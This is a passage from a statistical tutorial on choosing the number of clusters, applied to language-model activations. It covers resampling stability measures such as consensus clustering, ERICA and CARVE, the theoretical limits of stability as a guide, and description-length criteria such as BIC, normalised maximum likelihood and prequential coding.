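Consensus clustering, which Monti and colleagues introduced in 2003, can show which clusters are unstable, which a single number for each K does not. It records a score for every pair of points in a consensus matrix. As Wycik and colleagues describe it, each entry is the number of times two points shared a cluster, divided by the number of times both were in the subsample. If the clusters are stable, nearly all entries are close to 0 or 1, and sorting the rows by cluster shows solid blocks along the diagonal. The matrix grows with the square of the number of points,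 so a million activations would need 10¹² entries, and a researcher would have to use a much smaller sample.

A consensus matrix can show clean blocks even when the data has no clusters. Șenbabaoğlu, Michailidis and Li found in 2014 that consensus clustering divided random data with a single peak into apparently stable groups. For example, k-means with K = 2 cuts a long Gaussian cloud near its middle in every subsample. In a one-dimensional cloud, the cuts from two independent samples of 10,000 points are so close that fewer than 1% of points change sides. The consensus matrix would then show two nearly perfect blocks. Running the same procedure on a null reference shows how clean the blocks look when there are no clusters.

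Hennig's (2007) method gives each cluster its own score. The researcher clusters the full data, then draws new samples and clusters those. For each original cluster C, the score uses the most similar new cluster D, with similarity measured by the Jaccard coefficient:

J(C, D) = (number of points in both) / (number of points in at least one)

The stability of C is the average over many samples. The documentation for Hennig's software suggests trusting clusters with a stability of at least 0.75 and distrusting those below 0.6.

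These scores can identify one doubtful cluster among several good ones, but a bad choice of K can also lower the scores of real groups. Suppose the original clustering of the two-interval data splits the right interval, but half of the new samples split the left one instead. The left interval then has a Jaccard coefficient of 1 in half of the samples and 1/2 in the others, for an average of 0.75. Each half of the right interval has the same average, so the scores do not show which of the three clusters is a real group.

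### How much the samples should overlap

Lange and colleagues warned that shared points can make clusterings look more stable than they are. In the two-interval data set at K = 3, small chance differences between the intervals determine which one k-means splits. Two subsamples with many points in common share most of those differences, so they tend to split the same one. If each subsample independently takes a fraction f of a large data set, the probability that they split different intervals is about arccos(f)/π, averaged over data sets.

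| How the two samples are drawn | Probability of different splits | Instability at K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Half of the points each | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| With replacement, as many draws as points | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 80% of the points each | 0.20 | 0.051 |
| 90% of the points each | 0.14 | 0.036 |

The instability at K = 2 is 0 in every row, so the choice between two and three clusters stays the same. But the evidence against three clusters is less than a third as strong with 90% subsamples as with disjoint halves, so noise could hide it more easily.

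*Assessment of Stability in Partitional Clustering Using Resampling Techniques* (Mucha, 2016) compared the *bootstrap*, which draws with replacement, with subsamples of 60%, 75% and 90% of the data. In a small data set with three visible groups, only the bootstrap clearly identified three. In a mixture of three Gaussian clouds, the bootstrap again gave the clearest answer, and the 90% subsamples gave the worst. On the iris data, where two of the three species overlap, none of the schemes recovered three clusters.

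Mucha suspected that the bootstrap succeeds because of its repeated points, but left the question open. A simpler explanation, based on the calculation above, is that two bootstrap samples are only about as closely related as two subsamples of half the points. For researchers who want to avoid repeated points, Mucha recommends drawing a bootstrap sample and deleting the duplicates, which leaves about 63.2% of the points.

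Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (*ERICA*, 2026) prefer sampling without replacement because it leaves some points out for testing. They cite a 2020 study of Gaussian mixtures in which disjoint samples gave more reliable counts than either the bootstrap or overlapping subsamples. With disjoint halves, each clustering uses only half the data, so a rare cluster may have too few points in each half. This is usually a minor problem with millions of activations, as long as the researcher splits the table by document.

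### Normalisation

Unnormalised instabilities can't be compared directly across K, because random labels disagree more often as K grows. Under the minimal matching distance, random labels for K equal clusters disagree on about 1 − 1/K of the points, which is 0.5 for two clusters and 0.9 for ten. Lange and colleagues therefore divide the instability by its value for random labels.

This adjusts the scale but does not account for how stable k-means would be on data without clusters. A researcher can instead divide by the instability on a null reference, which has no clusters, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the reference is very stable. For example, k-means has only one best solution for every K on points spread evenly from 0 to 16, so the reference instability approaches 0 as the sample grows. At K = 2, the instability on the two-interval data also approaches 0, so the ratio approaches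 0/0. It is safer to test whether the real data are significantly more stable than the reference at each K.

In von Luxburg's experience, normalisation often made no difference, and in 2010 she knew of no thorough comparison of the methods. Reporting the instability before and after normalisation lets readers see whether the choice of K depends on normalisation.

### ERICA and CARVE

Choosing the most stable K tends to favour a few broad clusters. ERICA and CARVE, both published in June 2026, are meant to correct this. Like prediction strength and the rule of Ben-Hur and colleagues, they look for a larger K that is still stable instead of the K with the lowest instability.

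ERICA repeatedly clusters 80% of the data and assigns the remaining 20% to the resulting clusters. It matches each new cluster to the nearest one from a clustering of the full data and counts how often each point lands in each cluster. A point's score is the share of its assignments that go to its most frequent cluster. ERICA averages these scores within each cluster and then across clusters. The maximum is 1, and Sorooshyari and colleagues give 1/K as the baseline for random assignment. With a limited number of repeats, the true baseline is higher. In their 200 repeats, each point is held out about 40 times. If each assignment were a coin flip between K = 2 clusters, a point's more frequent cluster would still receive about 56% of its assignments.

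To choose K, ERICA goes through the candidates in order and keeps the last one that scores at least as high as the one before it, skipping any K that leaves a cluster without points of its own. On 10,000 points from four Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, k-means scored as follows:

| K | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERICA score | 1 | 0.816 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.696 |

Choosing the cluster count at the last rise in the score gives the correct four clusters, while choosing the count with the highest score would give two. Across 15 versions of this data set, ERICA found four clusters 14 times with k-means and all 15 times with Ward's method, which builds clusters by merging smaller ones. With single linkage, which merges clusters according to their closest points, it found four clusters in 11 of the 15 versions.

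These tests were easier than the paper's description of overlapping clouds suggests, because neighbouring centres are at least nine standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. On real data, the chosen number of clusters depended heavily on the clustering method. For three sets of breast cancer gene-expression data, k-means gave two, two and five clusters, while Ward's method gave six, seven and two. Earlier studies had proposed four subtypes.

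CARVE, by Wycik and colleagues, calculates two scores. The stability score is the average ARI between clusterings of two subsamples on their shared points. For the generalisability score, CARVE trains a classifier on one subsample's clusters, predicts labels for the held-out points, and compares these labels with a separate clustering of the same points. For either score, CARVE by default chooses the largest K whose average score is within one standard error of the best. It also calculates a consensus matrix, which it uses to produce the final clusters and to flag unstable points.

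Wycik and colleagues tested CARVE on six kinds of artificial data, each with five true clusters. Each kind had easy, medium and hard levels, with 20 data sets per level. The table gives the percentage of data sets at each level in which each method found five clusters.

| Data | CARVE stability | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds | 100, 70, 30 | 95, 90, 40 |
| Heavy-tailed clouds | 45, 10, 15 | 0, 15, 15 |
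| Heavy-tailed clouds with added noise coordinates | 75, 90, 25 | 85, 70, 10 |
| Circles | 100, 100, 70 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Crescents | 100, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Spirals | 80, 15, 10 | 70, 15, 5 |

CARVE clearly outperformed the silhouette score on circles and crescents, where the silhouette score does poorly because it favours compact groups. The silhouette score did better on Gaussian clouds at the medium and hard levels. The tests also allowed only counts from three to seven, which excluded two, the count that stability methods often wrongly favour.

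Another test ran k-means on Gaussian clouds with varying numbers of dimensions. With 50 dimensions, CARVE's default stability rule found the five clusters in 40% of data sets. With 525 or 1,000 dimensions, it never did, while the silhouette score still succeeded in at least half. An alternative CARVE rule, which accepts a larger K if its average falls within the central 95% of the scores at the best K, succeeded in 20%. Wycik and colleagues' description of the stability rules as essentially unaffected by dimension applies to how well the chosen clusters match the true labels, not to the cluster count. Since even GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activations, a count from the default rule would need checking on artificial data with a similar number of dimensions.

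## Why a stable clustering can have the wrong number of clusters

With enough data, a wrong K often gives clusters that barely change from one sample to the next, so the most stable K may not be the right one. Ben-David and colleagues proved this in 2006 for methods that always find the clustering that minimizes an objective, which for k-means is the average squared distance to the nearest centre. If only one clustering minimizes the objective on the distribution the data come from, instability falls to zero as the samples grow, whether or not K is right. Instability can stay above zero if several clusterings tie for the minimum, which usually happens because the data are symmetric.

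### Why a single best clustering is stable

The proof compares the clustering of each sample with the best clustering of the source, C*. A clustering's loss on a large sample is close to its loss on the source, so the clustering that is best on the sample also has nearly the lowest loss on the source. If C* is the only optimum, any clustering with nearly the same loss must group nearly all the points in the same way. The clusterings of two large samples are therefore both close to C*. The distance between them is at most the sum of their distances to C*, so it shrinks to zero as the samples grow.

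This argument holds even when K differs from the number of groups, so k-means is stable at every K for points spread evenly along a line, although they have no clusters.

### Why ties cause instability

The two-interval data set shows how symmetry causes instability. Replacing every x with 16 − x swaps the intervals and leaves the distribution unchanged, so a sample and its mirror image are equally likely. At K = 3, the two best solutions split different intervals and are mirror images of each other, so each fits better in half of all samples, regardless of sample size.

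The general proof turns this into a lower bound. Suppose t clusterings tie for best, and each differs from its mirror image by a distance of at least r. At least 90% of large samples give a clustering close to one of the t, so at least one of these clusterings attracts a share of 0.9/t or more. Its mirror image attracts the same share. Two samples that fall on opposite sides have clusterings at least r/2 apart, so

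instability ≥ (r/2) × (0.9/t)²

For the two intervals at K = 3, t is 2 and r is 1/4, so the bound is 0.025. The actual instability, calculated earlier, is 0.125.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that a tie for the best clustering causes instability even without symmetry. Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007) proved this for k-means in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* when the source has a finite number of possible points, so the proof applies to samples drawn with replacement from a saved table of activations.

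Without symmetry, the right K can be unstable while a wrong one is stable. Suppose the interval from 12 to 16 holds only about 0.84% of the points. With K = 2, cutting through the gap and cutting the large interval near 2.2 then give the same k-means objective value, so different samples lead to very different clusterings. K = 3 is stable because one solution is clearly best, with two centres in the large interval and one in the small one. If the small interval holds even fewer points, K = 2 becomes stable again, but k-means cuts the large interval instead of the gap.

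A tie also makes the result sensitive to a small part of the data. Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006), in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, found that when several solutions tie for best, the clustering becomes unstable once about √n of the n points change (about 1,000 in a million). When only one solution is best, the clustering is stable even if all the points are replaced.

### Stable fits with three and four clusters

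Ben-David and colleagues showed that a slight imbalance between the intervals makes K = 3 stable. If the right interval holds 51% of the points, splitting it gives an objective value of 0.823, compared with 0.843 for splitting the left one. Lower values are better, so clustering a large sample always splits the right interval.

K = 4 is stable even with equal weights. Cutting both intervals in half gives a loss of 0.33, while the main alternative, cutting one into three and leaving the other whole, gives 0.74. As the sample size grows, the instability at K = 4 approaches zero, so K = 4 ties with K = 2.

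The following table shows the approximate instability, measured by the pair-counting distance, when the intervals hold 49% and 51% of the points.

| Points in each sample | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

With 1,000 points, about a third of the samples split the lighter interval by chance, so K = 3 looks clearly worse than K = 2. With 100,000 points, almost none do, and the two clusterings disagree on fewer than one pair in 1,000.

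### Rescaling instability by the sample size

Instability may approach zero for every K, but at different speeds. In *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, Shamir and Tishby argued that researchers can still use these speeds to compare values of K. The natural way is to multiply the instability by √n, because chance errors in the positions of the centres shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

In the two-interval data with equal weights, the rescaled instability at K = 2 is 0, because the boundary lies in the gap. With K = 4, the boundaries near 2 and 14 cut through dense regions. Each of these boundaries typically shifts by about 1.84/√n between two samples of size n. The density of points there is 1/8 per unit of length, so a fraction of about 0.23/√n of the points changes sides at each boundary. Together, the two boundaries add about 0.46/√n to the pair-counting distance. Multiplying by √n gives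 a rescaled instability of about 0.46 at K = 4, whatever the sample size.

Real groups rarely have a completely empty gap between them. Shamir and Tishby therefore analysed three Gaussian groups centred at −μ, 0 and μ, each with a standard deviation of 1. The group at −μ holds two thirds of the points, and the others hold one sixth each. For μ = 8, their bounds for large samples are:

| K | Instability × √n |
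|---|---|
| 2 | At least 0.019 |
| 3 | At most 0.0004 |
| 4 | At least 0.4 |

With K = 3, the boundaries lie four standard deviations from the nearest group centres. With K = 2, k-means merges the two small groups, which puts the boundary only two standard deviations from the centre of the middle group. With K = 4, k-means has to split a group. In simulations with samples of 32 to about 4.2 million points, the ratios between the instabilities for these three values of K stayed roughly constant, and choosing the most stable K did not become less reliable as the samples grew.

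In *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, Shamir and Tishby extended the result to a wide range of distributions with a single best clustering. They derived a formula for the rescaled instability in large samples. This instability tends to be higher when many points lie along the cluster boundaries, when the clusters are widely spread, and when the cost changes little as the centres move.

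The most stable number of clusters, K, can differ from the number of groups in the data. In one published example, three Gaussian groups are separate, but one lies farther from the other two. K = 2 is then more stable than K = 3 because the single boundary at K = 2 lies in a sparser region. An earlier paper includes a similar case with recordings of five speech sounds, where the most stable K was three because the three vowels formed one cluster.

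Rescaling also needs a large enough sample, and no sample size is large enough for every distribution. In the data with weights of 49% and 51%, the rescaled instability at K = 3 is about 3.7 for 1,000 points and 4.5 for 10,000, then drops to 0.24 for 100,000. The closer the weights are to equal, the more points are needed before the instability drops. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) likewise concluded that, without strong assumptions about the data, no general bound exists on the difference between instability in a finite sample and its limit.

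### K-means with random starts

The 2006 theorem assumes the algorithm always finds the best solution, but ordinary k-means often stops at a local optimum that depends on the starting centres. This dependence can help reveal that K is too large. In the two-interval data with K = 3, two starting centres in the left interval and one in the right lead to final centres near 1, 3 and 14. The opposite arrangement leads to centres near 2, 13 and 15. Both are local optima even if the weights are unequal, so single runs from different starts keep giving different clusterings no matter how much data there is.

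*How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2009) proved a version of this for two Gaussian groups on a line, assuming unlimited data. In its numerical examples, the smaller group holds 20% of the points, and every starting centre lies within 2.5 standard deviations of a group's centre.

- With K = 2 and groups seven standard deviations apart, starting with one centre in each group always leads to a solution with one centre in each group.
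- With K = 3 and groups 14.5 standard deviations apart, the extra centre stays in the group where it started. If it is equally likely to start in either group, k-means splits each group about half the time.

These results depend on how the researcher chooses the starting centres. If there are ten equal groups and the starting centres are ten random points, the chance that each group gets one is about 0.04%. K-means may then be unstable even at the right K. Bubeck and colleagues analysed a better method, which draws more candidates than it needs, discards those that attract few points, and selects centres that are far apart. They proved that for well-separated groups on a line, this method is very likely to place at least one centre in each group if K is large enough.

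Repeating k-means from many starts and keeping the result with the lowest objective value brings back the problem that the 2006 theorem describes. In the two-interval data with K = 3, each start has about a 50% chance of reaching the better solution, so all ten starts in a set of ten miss it about once in 1,000 tries. Restarts improve each fit, but they remove much of the disagreement that would have shown K was too large.

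When K is too small, k-means may or may not give different clusterings from different random starts. Von Luxburg gives an example with three groups, at the upper left, lower left and upper right. When the groups are equally large, k-means with K = 2 nearly always merges the upper two, so the clustering looks stable. When the upper-right group holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the upper two and sometimes the left two. Merging the upper two gives a lower value of the k-means objective in both cases, so the second case is unstable because k-means sometimes stops at a worse solution, not because the two solutions are equally good.

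### Von Luxburg's verdict

Von Luxburg distinguishes between *jittering*, in which the boundaries of one solution shift slightly between samples, and *jumping*, in which k-means ends at a different solution. She expects jumping to matter more in practice because it moves more points. She attributes the claim that k-means is stable at every K largely to the assumption of a perfect algorithm. She is "cautiously optimistic" overall, and thinks stability can identify the right number of clusters when the data contain a few well-separated groups that k-means can represent by their centres.

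A cluster boundary can run through a dense region even when instability is low, although high instability usually does mean that a boundary runs through one. Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed counterexamples in which the centres vary from sample to sample only in directions parallel to the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves even though it cuts through a dense region. Von Luxburg considers these counterexamples artificial and unlikely to arise in practice.

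Her conclusions apply when there are about ten clusters, not 100. With many clusters, a bad boundary between two of them has little effect on the total score, and it is harder to place a starting centre in every group. She considers it "pretty useless" to ask whether a data set has 100 or 105 clusters. For long or curved groups, she doubts that the exact K matters much, because k-means has to split them anyway.

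### What this means for large tables of activations

A researcher who clusters millions of activations may get nearly perfect agreement for every small K, even after allowing for correlations between tokens. In the earlier example, a million tokens were equivalent to 38,500 independent ones. With that many points, the four-cluster fit to the two intervals would still have a Rand index of 0.998, even though it cuts both intervals in half.

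A clustering can also be unstable when the number of clusters is right. With thousands of clusters, k-means is unlikely to find the best solution, so runs may disagree because of their random starts rather than a bad choice of K.

Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, found little difference between values of K in a study of text embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces for whole texts. They used a small model called MiniLM to turn 30,000 political Twitter biographies into 384-dimensional vectors, then fitted Gaussian mixtures with 1 to 20 components. For each K, they compared the original clustering with 100 new ones in each of three tests:

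- fitting a random 80% of the biographies
- fitting a random 80% of the dimensions
- fitting all the data with a different seed

Miller and Alexander measured agreement by adjusted mutual information. It dipped by less than one standard deviation at K = 3 and was nearly flat beyond ten clusters in all three tests. They concluded that stability did not rule out any K, and they recommended choosing K by how useful and easy to interpret the clusters are. They also took the high agreement as a sign of real structure, but the 2006 theorem shows that agreement can be high without it. They did not run the same tests on a null reference. The 80% samples also share most of their biographies with the full data, which raises agreement.

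Miller and Alexander also tracked how the clusters changed as K increased. For each cluster at one K, they found the largest share of its members that came from a single cluster at K − 1. The average of these shares, which they call *proportional stability*, stayed above 0.8 for most K, and only eight of the 209 clusters from K = 2 to K = 20 had a share below 0.5. They interpreted this as evidence that new clusters mostly form by splitting old ones.

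These scores are less impressive when compared with scores from data that have no clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line into K equal pieces, the average score falls from 0.83 at K = 3 to 0.76 at K = 20, and no piece scores below 0.5. A line is much simpler than a 384-dimensional space, but this example shows that proportional stability also needs a null reference.

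The individual clusters were more informative than the averages. At every K from 6 to 11, some clusters had automatically generated names that included words such as "MAGA" and "Patriot". Another cluster, "Soulful Truths Matter", drew no more than 26% of its members from any one earlier cluster and broke up at higher K. The study used only one data set, one embedding model and one clustering method, so other texts may give different results.

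### Checks beyond a single stability score

If quadrupling the sample size halves the instability, the fits are probably jittering around one solution. If the instability hardly changes, they are probably jumping between solutions. If refitting the same sample from different starts then gives different results, the search is causing at least some of the instability. If many restarts on each sample give the same best solution, but that solution changes between samples, different solutions may fit the data almost equally well.

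The number of points near each boundary is another useful check. As with the dip test, a researcher can project held-out documents onto the line between two neighbouring centres, then compare the density at the midpoint with the density around the centres. In the two-interval data with K = 2, there are no points near the midpoint. With K = 4, the density at the cut inside each interval is the same as in the rest of that interval, so the cut does not follow a natural gap.

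Researchers can report each cluster's stability along with the density at its boundaries. Stability alone is not enough, because in large samples both halves of a split group can score close to 1. In the data with weights of 49% and 51%, all three clusters at K = 3 score close to 1 with 100,000 points, and only the density at the boundary inside the heavier interval shows that k-means has split a group.

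### A condition number for clusterings

Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, offer a test based on the distances between clusters rather than on repeated sampling. It asks whether every clustering with nearly the lowest cost must be similar to a reference clustering that the researcher has chosen. Let R be the largest distance from any point to the centre of its reference cluster, and let S be the smallest distance between two centres. For k-means, the condition number is

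κ = (R / (S − 2R))²

The formula requires S to be greater than 2R, so that balls of radius R around the centres do not overlap. If the reference clustering has the lowest cost, the share of points that another clustering assigns differently is at most roughly κ times its relative excess cost, plus a term for how far the centres have moved. So when κ is small, a clustering of nearly the same quality cannot differ much from the reference.

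In the two-interval data with K = 2, R is 2 and S is 12, so the condition number κ is 1/16. With K = 4, R is 1 and S is 2, so the margin S − 2R is zero and κ is infinite. κ distinguishes these two values of K, which have the same unscaled instability in large samples.

Li and Cao also give a condition under which the reference clustering is the only optimum for two clusters. If the smaller cluster holds a share c of the points, it is enough that

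S/R > 2 + 2/√c

For the two intervals, S/R is 6, so the condition holds when each interval has more than 25% of the points. The actual limit for these data is about 0.84%, so the condition can be much stricter than necessary.

The test is probably too strict for most raw activations, because a single distant point can increase R enough to make the balls overlap. In the two round 768-dimensional clouds described earlier, points typically lie about 28 units from their own centre. The centres are five units apart, but they would have to be more than 55 units apart for the test to apply. Li and Cao partly address this by treating points near the centres separately from those near the edges. When the balls do not overlap, the central points have a larger margin, so the method can sometimes guarantee their assignments even if those near the edges remain uncertain.

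## Choosing a cluster count by description length

In the two-interval data set, k-means with four clusters is stable in large samples, even though nothing in the data justifies splitting each interval in half. A criterion that penalizes every cluster can reject those splits. Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the penalty is the number of bits needed to describe the cluster. An extra cluster is justified only if it shortens the description of the points by more than that number of bits.

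### Probabilities as code lengths

An efficient code uses short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains the exact link between probability and codeword length, called the Kraft inequality. For any probability distribution over a list of outcomes, there is a code that uses about −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that makes the recorded data more probable therefore gives a shorter message.

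Activations are real numbers, so the sender has to round them before sending. Rounding more finely lengthens the message by the same amount for every model. This term doesn't affect comparisons between models, so the totals below leave it out.

The simplest scheme is the *two-part code*. The sender first describes the fitted model and then the data, using the code that the model defines:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

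The cluster count itself takes few bits to encode. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a code that uses about 2 log₂ K + 1 bits for a whole number K, which is 3 bits for two clusters and 31 for 32,000. Nearly all of a model's description length comes from its parameters.

### Half of log n per parameter

The sender also has to round the parameters, finely enough that the model still fits well but not so finely that it wastes bits. For a typical parameter, such as the mean of a Gaussian, an error of ε lengthens the data's part of the message by about nIε²/2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data determine the parameter.

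If the sender picks the value from a grid with spacing h, the average squared rounding error is h²/12. The spacing that makes the whole message shortest is then √(12/(nI)). The number of grid positions grows in proportion to √n, and naming one of them takes

log₂ √n + constant = ½ log₂ n + constant

bits. That is about 5 bits per parameter for a thousand points and 10 for a million, plus the constant. Chance errors in a fitted parameter also shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the sender states each parameter about as precisely as the data determine it.

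For a model with q such parameters, the total length is roughly

−log₂ (probability of the data under the best fit) + (q/2) log₂ n

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which many clustering packages report, is the same quantity in other units. It equals −2 ln(probability of the data) + q ln n, and dividing it by 2 ln 2 gives the expression above. Both leave out the constant. Grünwald and Roos give the conditions under which this formula holds, and Gaussians and most other standard distributions meet them. A mixture with a redundant component does not, because the data cannot determine that component's parameters, so for mixtures the term in q is only an approximation.

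### Boxes for the two intervals

Suppose the two-interval data set has n = 1,000 points, and each component is a box that spreads its points evenly between two ends. The density drops sharply at each end, so the data determine the end's position to within about 1/n rather than 1/√n, and the position takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to encode. The components' weights must add up to 1, so K boxes have K − 1 free weights, which take about 5 bits each.

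A single box from 0 to 16 has a density of 1/16, so each point takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With one box per interval, the density is 1/8 and each point takes 3 bits. Adding a third box means splitting one of the intervals, which leaves the density at 1/8.

| Boxes | Bits for the points | Bits for the ends | Bits for the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 20 | 0 | 4,020 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 40 | 5 | 3,045 |
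| 3 | 3,000 | 60 | 10 | 3,070 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 80 | 15 | 3,095 |

Two boxes give the shortest message. In a real sample of 1,000 points, a third box could leave out the widest chance gap between neighbouring points, but this would save only about 11 bits, less than the 25 bits the extra box adds to the message. The method also gives an answer for K = 1, which the basic stability procedure cannot do.

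### Normalised maximum likelihood

The two-part code depends on how the sender chooses the grid, which is why *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) calls the scheme ambiguous. Differences in the constant matter little when n is large and the model is small, but they can decide a close comparison between models with thousands of parameters.

*Normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) removes the grid. Take a model of two coin tosses in which the coin can have any bias. For each possible result, find the bias that makes it most probable. Two heads have probability 1 under a coin that always lands heads, and two tails have probability 1 under the opposite coin. The two mixed results have probability 1/4 each under a fair coin. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so they are not a probability distribution, but dividing each by 2.5 turns them into one:

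NML probability of x = (best-fit probability of x) / (sum of the best-fit probabilities of all possible data)

Every result now takes log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits more to encode than it would under the bias that fits it best. This number of extra bits is the model's complexity, which depends on how many different data sets the model can fit well, not just on its number of parameters. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes, no other code adds fewer bits in the worst case.

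For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum, and for a Gaussian this integral is infinite because the mean can be anywhere and the variance can be arbitrarily small. Hirai and Yamanishi (2012), in *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Coding for Exponential Family*, made the integral finite for Gaussian mixtures by limiting the length of the mean vector and setting a minimum variance. The result depends on these limits, so they normalised a second time to make it depend on them much less.

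They then measured how many points each criterion needed before its estimate of K was reliably close. With three clusters in three dimensions, the twice-normalised version needed 300 points, ordinary NML 600 and BIC 800. With three clusters in five dimensions, the twice-normalised version needed 300 and ordinary NML 800, while BIC did not reach the target at any sample size they tried. Hirai and Yamanishi (2017) later corrected their NML formula in *Upper Bound on Normalized Maximum Likelihood Codes for Gaussian Mixture Models*. The formula gives an upper bound rather than the exact length, but they found the correction left their experimental results unchanged.

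These gains are hard to reproduce on activations. The time to compute the twice-normalised length grows with n²K, which is around 10¹⁵ steps for a million points and 1,000 clusters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the NML integral as intractable for models such as deep networks and recommends prequential coding instead.

### Prequential coding

In *prequential* coding, the sender transmits no parameters at all. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the steps for labelled data, and the same steps work for activations:

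1. Sender and receiver agree on a starting model and a fitting procedure.
2. The sender encodes the first point with the starting model.
3. Both update the model on that point, so their copies stay identical.
4. The sender encodes the next point with the updated model, and so on.

The total length is the sum of −log₂ P over all points, where P is the probability the model gave a point before training on it. For coin tosses, a standard rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). Four heads in a row then have probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, so encoding them takes 1 + 0.42 + 0.26 + 0.19 = 1.87 bits. A code that assumes a fair coin takes 4 bits.

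A model with too many parameters predicts poorly early on, when it has little data for fitting those parameters. After i points, each parameter adds about 1/(2i) nats to the code length of the next point. The sum of 1/i up to n is about ln n, so each parameter adds about ½ ln n nats in total, or ½ log₂ n bits. This is the same half-log-n penalty as before, but deriving it this way doesn't require rounding the parameters.

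This derivation assumes the model is right. When a one-parameter model is wrong, Grünwald and Roos's correction multiplies the penalty by the variance of the data divided by the variance under the closest distribution in the model. If the model fixes the variance at 1 and the true variance is 4, the penalty is four times as large. With this correction, prequential coding can penalize complexity more or less than BIC does. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) removes the need for the correction by slightly altering each prediction. For a Gaussian with fixed variance, this means widening it a little.

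The total also depends on the order of the points. For activations, a researcher can shuffle the table by document, as for subsamples, then refit the mixture after each batch, using the same batches for every K.

### How the shape of a component sets the count

Most of a component's description length in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small comes from its covariance matrix. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has 768 parameters for its centre, 295,296 for its covariance and one for its weight. A spherical Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction, has one covariance parameter instead of 295,296.

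| Component | Parameters | Cost at a million points |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 770 | about 7,700 bits |
| Separate variance for each coordinate ("diagonal") | 1,537 | about 15,300 bits |
| Full covariance | 296,065 | about 2.95 million bits |

The parameters of a small cluster should take somewhat fewer bits to describe, because a component's centre and covariance depend only on its own points. The version of BIC that Hirai and Yamanishi used therefore assigns each of these parameters half the logarithm of the number of points in the cluster. For a full-covariance cluster of 10,000 points, this lowers the parameters' description length to about 1.97 million bits, or 197 bits per point.

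When a component's parameters take this many bits to describe, the shortest description can miss obvious clusters. Consider the two round 768-dimensional clouds described earlier, with centres five standard deviations apart and half the points in each. A single full-covariance Gaussian can stretch to cover both clouds, so using two saves only about 0.45 bits per point. At a million points this is 450,000 bits, far below the 2.95 million needed to describe the second component, so the shortest description has one cluster. The second component would start to shorten the description at about 7.5 million points. With spherical components, the saving is 3.5 bits per point, and about 1,100 points are enough.

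Spherical components cause the opposite error, splitting one cluster into several. Suppose a single Gaussian cloud has a standard deviation of 5 along one axis and 1 along all the others. Cutting it in half with two spherical components saves about 10 bits per point. At a million points, that is 10 million bits, while describing the second component takes only 7,700. The criterion would keep cutting the cloud into shorter pieces. A cluster count chosen by description length is therefore meaningless unless the shape of the components is specified.

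Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, found the same dependence in real data. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the activity of ten genes in 3,005 mouse brain cells, which biologists had sorted into seven types. The most probable count was eight with full covariance matrices and 16 with diagonal ones. The diagonal components mostly split the full-covariance clusters. The clusters matched the seven cell types only loosely, with an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.38, even though the count of eight was close to seven.

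### Gaussians for the two intervals

The boxes worked well on the two intervals because they had exactly the right shape. Nobody knows the right shape for a group of activations, and most researchers use Gaussians. The next table gives the approximate total length in bits for the same calculation with Gaussian components, each with a mean, a variance and a weight.

| Points | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
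|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 342 | 347 | 351 |
| 1,000 | 3,280 | 3,240 | 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 32,580 | 32,050 | 31,520 |

With 100 points, two components give the shortest message, but with 1,000, four give a shorter one than two. A single Gaussian takes about 0.25 more bits per point than a uniform distribution to encode an evenly filled interval. Two Gaussians side by side reduce this excess to about 0.14 bits. Averaged over the whole data set, the extra Gaussian saves 0.055 bits per point, but describing it adds 1.5 log₂ n bits for n points. It therefore shortens the total message beyond about 200 points. At a million points, it saves about 55,000 bits and adds 30.

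When the assumed cluster shape is wrong, more data makes the chosen cluster count worse. The reduction in description length from a better fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for extra clusters grows only with log n. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to these criteria's goal of predicting the data well. Spurious components improve the predictions by compensating for errors in the assumed shape.

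### The theorem of Cai, Campbell and Broderick

The strongest version of this objection comes from Bayesian statistics, where the researcher assigns a prior probability to every K and uses the data to update it to a posterior probability. This approach is closely related to description length, because the probability of the data averaged over a prior on the parameters also defines a code. If every K has the same prior probability, a K whose message is 25 bits shorter than another's is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as probable.

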